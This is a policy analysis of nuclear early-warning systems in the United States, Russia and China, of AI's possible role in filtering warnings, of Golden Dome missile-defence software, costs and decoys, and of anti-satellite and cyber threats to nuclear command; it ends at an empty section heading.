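The software is the same in the first two rows, and so is what a leader would see on the screen. The difference comes from the prior, the chance of an attack before the alarm is taken into account, which no sensor measures. Leaders have to estimate it from intelligence and their reading of the other side, and in a crisis they may well estimate badly. If they believe the prior is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, an alarm that seems 99 per cent likely to be real has only a 50 per cent chance of being so.

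The assumed rate of one false alarm in 100,000 days is also optimistic. The United States had at least four serious ones between 1960 and 2026, or roughly one every 6,000 days. The Moon caused one, the training data another and the faulty chip two. At that rate the crisis figure would be about 86 per cent, though the equipment has changed so much since 1980 that the old rate is a weak guide to the present one.

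A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. Two systems of the same quality would then both give a false alarm on the same day about once in 10 billion days, and 99.9 per cent of double alarms on calm days would be real. But if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms came with a matching false report from the second, because both reports passed through the same faulty computer, only about 9 per cent of those double alarms would be real.

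Petrov's reasoning fits the same formula. Suppose only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while any false alarm might look like that. Then, even on a crisis day, the alarm has only about a 50 per cent chance of being real.

### Three command systems in late 2026

American engineers built much of the US system with analogue equipment and are now replacing it with digital equipment. Hays expects the change to make the system faster and let its parts work together more easily, but also to give intruders new ways in. Old equipment resists some kinds of cyberattack because of its age. The changeover may be the riskiest stage, since the points where old and new systems join are weak spots.

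The work covers nearly every step between the sensor and the order. The FORGE programme is replacing the ground software that processes data from missile-warning satellites. In 2024 the Air Force awarded a $13 billion contract to replace the E-4B, the president's flying command post. The head of US Strategic Command has led the whole effort since 2018, but Hays finds that several organisations still share too many responsibilities.

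He also identifies a problem with certification. American warning satellites are formally certified to work exactly as intended in a nuclear crisis. The Pentagon is now adding many cheaper satellites, some with commercial links, and is launching them before anyone has worked out how to certify them. An alert from a certified satellite might be enough to wake the president, but it isn't clear what officers should do with an alert from an uncertified one.

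Radar coverage also has a gap to the south. The United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia because the main threat came over the Arctic, but in 2021 China tested a system that could approach from the south. In such an attack, the warning crew might have only satellite reports for longer, leaving less time for the two-source check.

The best-known component of Russia's system is Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command, the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they decided to fire, rockets would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. By his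 account, Perimeter is only partly automatic, because the officers still have to decide. It went into service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Whether Russia has since reduced the officers' role is not public.

Perimeter can make launch on warning less necessary, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will happen even after his own death has less reason to fire on an uncertain alarm. Perimeter is also dangerous, because its sensors might falsely detect an attack. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. One likely reason is that Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles and has long feared a strike on its leadership, whereas the United States keeps more of its warheads on submarines at sea.

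Russia has not given up launch on warning. Its published nuclear policy, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for nuclear use. Such data depend on the condition of the sensors. After its old warning satellites failed in 2014, Russia relied on ground radars, which detect incoming missiles later than satellites do, until replacement satellites began to reach orbit in late 2015.

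China has the newest of the three warning systems, and its posture is changing the most. For decades it stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could not launch within minutes. For several years the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress have described a move toward what Chinese officers call "early warning counterstrike", which closely resembles launch on warning. According to the December 2025 edition, Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. That would put Chinese warning times in the same range as Blair's estimate for American crews. The Pentagon has reason to stress Chinese progress when it asks Congress for money, so its judgement of how far China has moved deserves some caution.

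Chinese documents point in the same direction but don't go as far. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites a November 2025 white paper that lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building. The white paper doesn't announce a launch-on-warning policy, and it repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese planners could argue that launching on warning is compatible with that promise, because the other side would already have launched. But if the warning were false, China would have struck first without knowing it.

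According to Saalman, orders for a nuclear campaign would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission, the party body that controls the armed forces, to the launch units. This saves time by bypassing the joint commands that run conventional operations. Warning data, however, go to joint command posts in the regional theatres for analysis. A fast-response posture would therefore depend on software to move warnings from the theatres to Beijing, and public sources give little detail on how that link works.

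### What AI does in these systems now

In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June 2026 War on the Rocks interview, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but they also mentioned work on AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers.

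Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Whether such projects contradict Shanahan depends on where nuclear command begins, because a program that decides which tracks a warning officer sees helps determine what the president is told, even though it plays no part in launching weapons.

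American officials rule out letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision on nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated that commitment in March 2025, while telling Congress that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. China joined the United States in November 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia was not part of that statement.

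The word "informing" is the difficult one. Filters have discarded sensor signals without human review since the 1950s, when engineers built the first computers to process radar returns, and warning systems could not run without them. If a learning program takes over that job, a person may still make every decision that officials have promised to reserve for people, but using information that no person has checked.

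### Whether AI would improve warning

Satellites and radars produce more data each year, and Agahi argues that analysts may not get through it fast enough in a crisis. AI could help by comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and by monitoring the sensors for odd readings that suggest a broken part. Such monitoring might well have caught the faulty chip that sent randomly changing missile counts in June 1980.

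Better filtering could give leaders more time to decide. Hays points out that clearer and more certain warning data would allow longer conferences among more people. Some Chinese scholars take a similar view. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other and can't guess each other's intentions.

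With the invented numbers, if AI cut false alarms to a tenth of their previous rate, an alarm on a calm day would be real about 9 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, so about ten in eleven alarms would still be false. In a crisis, the share of alarms that were real would rise from 99 per cent to 99.9. The improvement would matter most at levels of tension in between, when leaders would take an alarm seriously but still have reason to doubt it.

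Critics reply that it would be hard to know whether the improvement was real. With no real attacks to learn from, a program would have to train partly on simulations, and it might then classify the training data behind the 1979 false alarm as a real attack with high confidence. Engineers could guard against this by testing the program on old false alarms, but a few dozen cases could not establish an error rate as low as one in 100,000 days.

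An AI system could also weaken the check that two independent sources provide. If it combined satellite and radar data into a single score, an officer would see one number instead of two reports, and an error in the combining program would affect the data from both sources. Designers could avoid this by keeping the separate reports on the screen, but people with seven minutes to decide may look only at the score.

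Shanahan worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, particularly under stress and time pressure. Hays gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The case supports his warning about haste better than a warning about trust in machines, because the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while members of the crew believed it was descending. A clearer case of automation bias occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the crew of an American Patriot air-defence system accepted its classification of a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both airmen.

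Orlando concludes from the Petrov case that human judgement has to stay central to deterrence. The history supports him, since people caught all the false alarms described here. But those people could check the machine against raw data from the sensor sites, screens at other command posts, and their own sense of what a real attack would look like. A person who has only the AI's assessment has little basis for overruling it, so keeping a human in the loop guarantees less than it appears to. Shanahan adds that decision-makers may not even know that AI shaped the intelligence they are given. Saalman cites a Chinese expert, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, who says that if nobody can explain how an AI-enabled nuclear control system reached its conclusion, leaders may doubt it in an emergency even when it is right.

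Even a perfect detector couldn't establish what a launch means. The Russian radars of 1995 tracked the Norwegian rocket accurately. Agahi argues that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that AI systems may lack. In the Bayes calculation, this political judgement is part of the prior. Some AI projects try to supply that judgement by estimating an adversary's intentions. The evidence for AI is weakest here, because data on the intentions of governments close to nuclear war are even rarer than data on missile launches.

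The risk grows if software tries to predict launches before they happen. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) argues that AI is entering American systems for "left of launch" operations, which aim to spot an enemy preparing to fire and stop the missile on the ground. The article relies on contracts and officers' statements, which are better evidence of what the military wants than of what its systems can do. Still, a prediction couldn't be checked the way an ordinary warning can, because a missile that hasn't left the ground has no exhaust plume for a satellite to see and no flight path for radar to track.

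Much of the argument for AI in warning systems rests on speed, and the value of speed depends on a policy of launch on warning. SIPRI (2025) cautions that the risk of miscalculation may rise if AI pushes leaders to react faster. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear states move away from postures that require prompt counterattack, which would remove most of the need for haste. The United States could do this more easily than Russia or China because its submarines would survive to retaliate. But it would have to accept that an attacker might destroy most of its silos while the president waited to be sure the attack was real.

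## Satellites and missile defence

A missile warning and the order to respond may both pass through satellites, and Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would rely on satellites even more. Satellites detect launches, track missiles, carry messages, supply positions and time, and map targets. They have good substitutes on the ground or in the air for some of these jobs, but hardly any for others.

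### What nuclear forces need from space

Satellites improve missile warning mainly by giving more time. American infrared satellites watch from about 36,000 kilometres up, where each can see roughly two-fifths of the Earth. A ground radar cannot see a missile 1,000 kilometres up until it is within roughly 3,500 kilometres. Without any satellites, the United States' forward radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain would still give it about 15 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, about half of what the satellites give.

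Radar is a much worse substitute when the weapon flies low. A hypersonic glider, which separates from its rocket and then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, might travel at a height of 50 kilometres. A radar would detect it only within about 800 kilometres, a distance the glider could cover in under five minutes. The US Space Force is putting infrared satellites into low orbit to track such weapons throughout their flight.

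If the United States lost its six AEHF communications satellites, it could still send launch orders by landline, relay aircraft and very low frequency radio. These links carry far less data, and submarines can't reply by very low frequency radio.

Ballistic missiles depend least on satellite navigation because inertial guidance works without it. Bombers and cruise missiles use satellite navigation, and it helps submarines check their position. GPS satellites also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which would help a president who had decided to wait and see whether an attack was real.

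Imaging satellites have no real substitute for mapping targets, because no ground sensor can photograph another country's interior. But most mapping takes place in peacetime, so a state that lost its imaging satellites on the first day of a war would still know where the enemy's silos were. It would lose track of the mobile launchers, which Russia and China both have in large numbers.

### What Golden Dome is supposed to stop

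The United States has a small national missile defence, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The Pentagon built it to stop a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea, and it has hit its targets in a little over half of its intercept tests. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The Congressional Research Service notes that the missile-defence policy in US law still reflects the earlier strategy of relying on nuclear deterrence against those two countries.

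General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer in charge of Golden Dome, described a more modest start in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing equipment to defend against a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

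Guetlein hasn't published the design. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* speculates that the 2028 version could be the existing interceptors in Alaska plus some shorter-range batteries and extra protection for Washington and Strategic Command's headquarters. If so, most of what is new in 2028 will be the software that connects the parts, which Guetlein calls the "glue layer". His schedule, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*, puts this software first, followed by interceptors in 2027.

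### What the control software has to do

American air-defence units usually come as packages, each with its own sensor, interceptors and control system. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the Army's missile-defence forces, said Golden Dome would break up these packages so that any sensor could guide the best-placed interceptor, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, called this perhaps the biggest challenge. He estimated in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* that the software would have to connect a dozen or more control systems and show operators a missile's whole flight on one screen.

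The software first has to work out which sensor reports refer to the same object. If a satellite and a radar each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the reports. A radar misaligned by a hundredth of a degree misplaces objects 3,000 kilometres away by about 500 metres, so the software may pair a warhead detected by one sensor with a piece of debris detected by the other. Correct pairing improves accuracy. Two independent position estimates with typical errors of 300 and 400 metres combine into one with a typical error of 240 metres if the software gives more weight to the better one.

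Missile defence software also has to tell warheads from decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down, so the software has to look for differences in temperature, brightness, radar reflection and wobble. Air strips away the light decoys on re-entry, but by then a defender has about a minute left and can protect only a small area.

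Suppose, using invented numbers, that each missile releases one warhead and nine decoys, and that the program flags 90 per cent of warheads but also 20 per cent of decoys. It would then flag 2.7 objects per missile on average, and the defence would not fire at one warhead in ten. A stricter setting would waste fewer interceptors but miss more warheads. Designers of warning software face the same trade-off.

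The next step is to choose which interceptor to fire at each warhead. If ten batteries faced ten warheads and each fired one interceptor at a randomly chosen target, some warheads would be targeted more than once and, on average, about 3.5 would not be targeted at all. A single program controlling all the batteries could assign one interceptor to each warhead. It could also save interceptors by waiting to see whether the first shot hit. If each interceptor works 60 per cent of the time, firing two at once gives an 84 per cent chance of a hit. Firing the second only after a miss gives the same chance and uses 1.4 interceptors on average, but there may not be time for a second shot.

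The US military services have to hand targets over to one another. Space Force satellites might track a missile before Army or Navy interceptors try to hit it, and each service needs to know what the previous one saw and whether it hit anything. Three layers of defence that each stop half the warheads would let through one in eight if their failures were independent. But if the first layer labels a warhead as a decoy and passes on the label, the other two may ignore it as well.

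The people involved in Golden Dome will also have to divide the work among three main operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida. ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome* reported that planners were due to settle the centres' roles in late October 2026.

### The tests so far

Nine companies are writing the control software. Guetlein's office started with six in 2025 and later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Each has its own contract, but they decide together what to build and who should build it. They can vote out a member that falls behind, though Guetlein's chief engineer makes the final decision. They had not expelled any company by March 2026. The government owns the technical baseline, so it should be able to replace a company without starting again.

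That month Guetlein said that the group had recently run a live demonstration and that its network was so far "comparable" to the older control systems of the Army and the Missile Defense Agency. He gave no details. Matching those systems is a reasonable first goal, since nobody would switch to something worse. Running them all together is harder, and a program could match each one separately without being able to do that.

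Two larger tests followed, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said that they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). He also said that they were the biggest the Pentagon had done in terms of locations and ranges. Guetlein called them very promising. Neither officer gave the number of targets, the error rate or the kinds of decoy, if any, so outsiders can conclude little more than that the tests took place. Gibson planned bigger tests over the following year, if Congress funded them.

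A separate contest for space-based interceptors gives some reason for caution about such announcements. Guetlein said in August that all 12 competing companies had passed the first of four milestones. On 30 November, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* relayed a report that the Pentagon had dropped three of them, including SpaceX, from the group writing software to control the armed satellites, and two others from work on firing the interceptors. The reason given was poor performance at that first milestone.

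Both accounts could be true, since a company might meet a minimum standard and still rank too low to continue. The Pentagon and the five companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The second milestone will be more informative because it requires companies to fly their systems and put an interceptor at a chosen point in space. Those flights are due to begin in 2027, and the Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that succeeds.

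### Why the cost estimates differ by a trillion dollars

Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion through 2035, up from $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the cost of a shield that would broadly meet Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending on the design.

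Much of the difference comes from space-based interceptors, which account for about 60 per cent of the Budget Office's total. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reported that the office assumed 7,800 of them, enough to engage only ten missiles at once. So many are needed because the satellites keep moving, and at any moment almost all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. An interceptor has to reach the missile while its engines are burning, and Minuteman III's main stages burn for three minutes.

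The satellites also have to fly so low that air drag would bring them down within about five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Replacing 7,800 satellites every five years means launching about 1,560 a year. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert quoted in the same article, objected that the Budget Office had to guess how many interceptors the Pentagon would want and what type.

Guetlein makes the same objection, saying that outsiders are estimating the cost of something he isn't building. He may be right, but according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon refused the Budget Office's requests for briefings that could have corrected the estimate. The two figures also cover different periods. Guetlein's first stage doesn't need 7,800 satellites, but it is much more doubtful that $185 billion could pay for the shield Trump ordered.

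Golden Dome's funding for 2027 was still unsettled at the end of November 2026. Of the $17.5 billion the Pentagon wanted, $17.1 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had suggested in September that the bill was unlikely to pass. In October, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that leading senators had doubts about the shield's effectiveness and cost.

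Senate appropriators then wrote $9.4 billion for Golden Dome into the regular defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This was a little over half of the total request and more than 20 times the $400 million the administration had requested through the regular budget. The Republican-led committee said that relying on reconciliation threatened the programme, according to Lawrence's (2026) *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. Its bill therefore looks more like an attempt to make the programme's funding more secure than an attempt to stop it.

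The bill hadn't become law, and the government was running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December. Smith (2026), in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*, reported that the White House had asked for $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next stopgap and warned that production would otherwise have to stop.

The Senate bill also included an extra $170 million for missile-defence software, compared with $32 billion for interceptors. Wallace's spending test would barely detect a sum that small.

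### How a leaky shield could still matter

The Budget Office concluded that even its $1.2 trillion system couldn't fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Critics nevertheless worry that missile defence could weaken deterrence, because a state that had already suffered a first strike would have far fewer warheads left to retaliate with.

Suppose one state has 300 warheads that can reach its rival, and the rival's defence can stop 40. The numbers are again invented.

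| | Warheads launched | Stopped | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 300 | 40 | 260 |
| Retaliation after losing 70% | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Retaliation after losing 85% | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Retaliation after losing 90% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The defence makes almost no difference against the full attack, because 260 warheads would still destroy the rival as a functioning country, but it stops nearly all of the warheads in an attack of 45. A government with 300 warheads might therefore fear that its rival could strike first and survive the reply, even if the rival had no such plan.

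The example depends on the defence having a fixed capacity. If it stopped a fixed share of incoming warheads, say 13 per cent, then 39 of the 45 surviving warheads would get through. Real defences probably fall in between. They have a limited number of interceptors, but they can also fail against a small attack.

The first strike also has to succeed almost completely. If it destroys 70 per cent of the warheads instead of 85, ten times as many get through the defences. An attacker would have to find mobile launchers and submarines, and the victim would have to wait for the strike to land instead of launching on warning. Few leaders would accept even five nuclear explosions on their cities to win.

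A limited American missile defence is a more serious problem for China than for Russia because China has a smaller arsenal. Russia has about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads, so losing 90 per cent of them would leave it 170, far too many for a defence that stops 40. China had about 600 warheads in all in 2025, and many couldn't reach the United States.

The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) notes that members of Congress have argued about this since the 1950s, with some warning that defences could weaken deterrence or feed a missile competition. The Washington think tank CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* disagrees, arguing that the United States should base its security on superiority instead of hoping that Russia and China will stop expanding their forces. This argument is persuasive only if both countries would expand their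 forces just as much without Golden Dome.

Critics have a weaker case against the first stage. If it protects American leaders from a surprise strike, it makes American retaliation more certain, as second-strike capability requires. But interceptors that protect Washington from a surprise attack would protect it equally well from retaliation, and a rival can't tell from their location which purpose the Pentagon intended.

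### Why decoys may be cheaper than interceptors

The usual reply to fears about an imperfect missile shield is that the other side can defeat it cheaply. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, turned this into a test, saying that a defence was worth building only if adding to it cost less than adding the offensive weapons needed to overcome it.

Space-based interceptors fail this test badly on the Budget Office's figures. They account for 60 per cent of the $1.2 trillion total and can engage ten missiles at once, which works out at about $70 billion per missile. Sentinel, an expensive missile programme, would cost about $350 million per deployed missile on the Pentagon's 2024 estimate, including silos and command centres. The offence is therefore about 200 times cheaper. This comparison somewhat overstates the offence's advantage, because the satellites could engage another ten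 missiles launched later, and their price might fall with mass production. Guetlein himself told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats can't work over the long term, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*.

Adding warheads is an inefficient way to prepare for a first strike, because the strike would destroy most of them. In the example, the state that loses 85 per cent of its force would need about 267 more warheads for 40 more to survive. Decoys are more efficient because they travel with the warheads that survive. If each of the 45 surviving warheads came with nine decoys, the defence would face 450 objects and could stop 40 of them.

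| Defender's ability to tell warheads from decoys | Warheads arriving, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 |
| Flags 90% of warheads and 20% of decoys | about 32 |
| None | about 41 |

The interceptors are the same in every row, but the defence ranges from nearly complete to nearly useless depending on how well its software can pick out warheads. A rival couldn't tell which row applied. A cautious planner in Moscow or Beijing would probably assume the first row, and one in Washington would assume the last.

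Decoys add weight, they have to look convincing to several kinds of sensor, and a state can't be sure they work without flight tests that its rival may watch. The best argument for putting interceptors in space is that they could hit a missile while its engines are burning, before it releases its decoys. An attacker could counter this by launching many missiles at once from the same region, since the Budget Office's 7,800 satellites could engage only ten.

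Some opponents of missile defence think its technical record settles the debate. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* cites the physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who found that the United States had spent around $500 billion on ballistic missile defence over seven decades with little to show for it. Cato campaigns for lower military spending. Past failures are decent evidence that decoys will remain a problem, as they have been throughout, but weaker evidence about software that connects sensors, because computing has changed so much.

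### Russian and Chinese counterparts

Russia has had a missile defence around Moscow for decades. It has about 68 short-range interceptors, which Western analysts believe carry nuclear warheads. A nuclear explosion reduces the need to hit an incoming warhead precisely, and perhaps the need to identify it, but would also disrupt the defender's own radars. Russia launched six replacement warning satellites between 2015 and 2022, but independent analysts have questioned how many still work. It has no publicly known equivalent of the American tracking satellites in low orbit.

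China is closer to matching the whole American design. Besides building infrared warning satellites, it has announced several tests since 2010 of interceptors that hit missiles in space. It has also launched many imaging satellites, including one in 2023 that orbits at about 36,000 kilometres and can stay over the western Pacific.

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that engineers in Nanjing had built a prototype data system that could track up to 1,000 missiles launched at China from anywhere in the world. If the claim is true, the system would be a direct counterpart to Golden Dome's glue layer. The claim came from the developers, and no independent group has tested it.

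### Weapons against satellites

Golden Dome's satellites would themselves be targets. The table separates capabilities that states have demonstrated from those that they or their rivals only claim.

| Method | Demonstrated | Alleged or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile against a low satellite | United States (1985, 2008), China (2007), India (2019), Russia (2021), each against its own satellite | |
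| Missile against a high satellite | A Chinese rocket climbed to about 30,000 km in 2013, by outside estimates | That the flight tested a weapon; China called it scientific |
| Satellite that approaches another | Russia and China have both done this; a Chinese satellite towed a dead one in 2022 | That these satellites are weapons; that Russia released a projectile in orbit in 2020 |
| Jamming | Widespread interference with satellite navigation around Ukraine and the Baltic | That a rival could jam the satellites that carry nuclear orders |
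| Blinding by laser | | Russia says its Peresvet laser can do this |
| Nuclear explosion in space | An American test in 1962 disabled several satellites | That Russia is developing a weapon to put in orbit |

The anti-satellite weapons demonstrated so far mainly threaten satellites in low orbit. American missile-warning satellites and AEHF communications satellites fly much higher, and a missile would take hours to reach them, giving warning of the attack. But there are few of them, so each loss would matter. The tracking satellites and any space-based interceptors would be easy to reach, but there would be enough of them to withstand some losses. Intruders could also try to disable either group through its computer networks on the ground.

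Missile-defence interceptors can also destroy satellites. In 2008 the US Navy used one to destroy a failing spy satellite, after engineers had modified the software. A satellite is an easier target than a warhead because it follows a predictable path and carries no decoys. Rivals could therefore regard thousands of interceptors in orbit as thousands of anti-satellite weapons, whatever their official purpose.

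Jamming is the most common of these attacks and the least destructive. In 2024 the Finnish airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because of interference with satellite navigation, which Estonia blamed on Russia. Engineers designed AEHF to resist jamming, so public reports of interference with navigation signals are weak evidence of whether Russia could cut off American nuclear forces.

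The alleged Russian nuclear anti-satellite weapon attracts the most attention but has the least public evidence to support it. In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. Officials described the weapon as nuclear. President Vladimir Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits. In April Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

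American officials have linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. Russia says it is testing equipment. The officials say the satellite carries no weapon, but they doubt Russia's explanation because the radiation in that orbit, though high, is too weak for the kind of test Russia describes. In 2025 commercial tracking firms reported that the satellite appeared to be tumbling. Its orbit and motion can be tracked independently, but the link to a weapon rests on intelligence that the United States hasn't released.

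In 1962 the United States tested a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped the radiation, which damaged satellites for months. A similar explosion today would threaten thousands of satellites in low orbit, including Russian and Chinese ones. The high satellites that give warning and carry nuclear orders would probably survive, so the explosion would do little to protect Russia from American retaliation. It would help Russia much more against a missile shield with interceptors in low orbit.

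## Cyber operations against nuclear systems

An attacker can cut off a satellite service without touching the satellite. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that linked customers in Ukraine and the rest of Europe to KA-SAT, a communications satellite belonging to the American company Viasat. The satellite kept working. In Germany, the wind-turbine maker Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines, which went on generating electricity. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack in May.

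The Ukrainian army was one of the customers. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but he later said that the army relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite service as a backup. The attack therefore did limited damage to the army, even though it came at the best possible moment. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems within weeks. The AEHF satellites that carry American nuclear orders would be a much harder target. But armed forces also use a great deal of ordinary telecommunications equipment, and RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) points out that civilians own much of it and defence ministries don't directly control it.

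### Sabotage and audits

No government has publicly admitted a cyber attack on another state's nuclear weapons or command system. The best-documented cases concern Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz. Most investigators attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has confirmed this.

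The US government was more open about its June 2025 bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites. It has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in that operation and again against Venezuela in January 2026, according to Trinkunas and Lin. Officials kept the details secret, so outsiders can't judge how much these capabilities contributed. The admission is still good evidence that American planners now treat cyber operations as a normal part of a strike on a nuclear site.

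The evidence of attempts to sabotage missiles is weaker. In 2014 the heads of the US Army and Navy called for "left-of-launch" and other non-kinetic means of missile defence, in a memo that The New Republic believes was the first public use of the term. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme three years earlier. Many North Korean tests then failed, but new missiles often fail anyway, and the reporters couldn't establish how many failures sabotage had caused.

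The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in October 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control within a day. In another, the testers found that the programme had corrected only one of 20 problems found in an earlier assessment. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic.

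GAO did not name the weapons, so its findings can't be applied directly to Minuteman or Trident. In a 2022 audit that was more directly about nuclear weapons, GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk, including for the information technology inside nuclear weapons or in contact with them. GAO was assessing management practices and did not claim that anyone could interfere with a warhead.

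### Spying or preparing to attack

An intruder who wants to steal information from a network and one who wants to disable it both have to get in, learn how the network fits together, stay hidden and keep a way of returning. They differ only at the end, when one copies data and the other alters or destroys something. A victim who discovers the intrusion before then has little evidence of its purpose. Spying that a government considers defensive can therefore look to its target like the start of an attack, a problem Ben Buchanan called the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2016 book.

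A victim may correctly identify an intrusion as spying and still be attacked through it later, because a government that breaks into a network to read its traffic can use the same access to shut it down a year later. To rule this out, the victim would have to predict what the other government will want in a future crisis, which that government may not know itself.

American officials faced this problem with Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two hacking groups that they link to the Chinese state. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, told a House committee that the groups' activity was a shift away from traditional espionage and a sign of preparation for a possible conflict. She said it could let China disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. Much of the American case about Volt Typhoon is based on its choice of targets, such as water and power utilities,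 which hold little information useful to spies. China denies involvement, and its national computer-virus centre has claimed that American agencies invented the story.

An observer can't infer an intruder's intent from its target in a nuclear network, because everything there is worth stealing. A state can have reassuring reasons for wanting to know how its rival issues launch orders. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that cyber espionage could give each side a better understanding of the other's intentions before and during a crisis. A Russian officer who found American software in a launch network could not rule out that explanation, but the 2014 memo would give him reason to suspect a more hostile one.

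The victim of an intrusion may lose its ability to retaliate if it treats preparation for an attack as spying, or may put its forces on alert for no reason if it makes the opposite mistake. Russia's published nuclear policy includes enemy action against critical state or military sites among the conditions for nuclear use, if disrupting those sites would undermine Russia's nuclear response. The policy does not exclude cyber attacks, and it does not specify how Russia would treat an intruder who had not yet disrupted anything.

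An accidental fault can also look like an attack. In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. The Air Force traced the problem to a circuit card, but it had days to investigate because the failure happened in peacetime.

### Why secret access makes a poor threat

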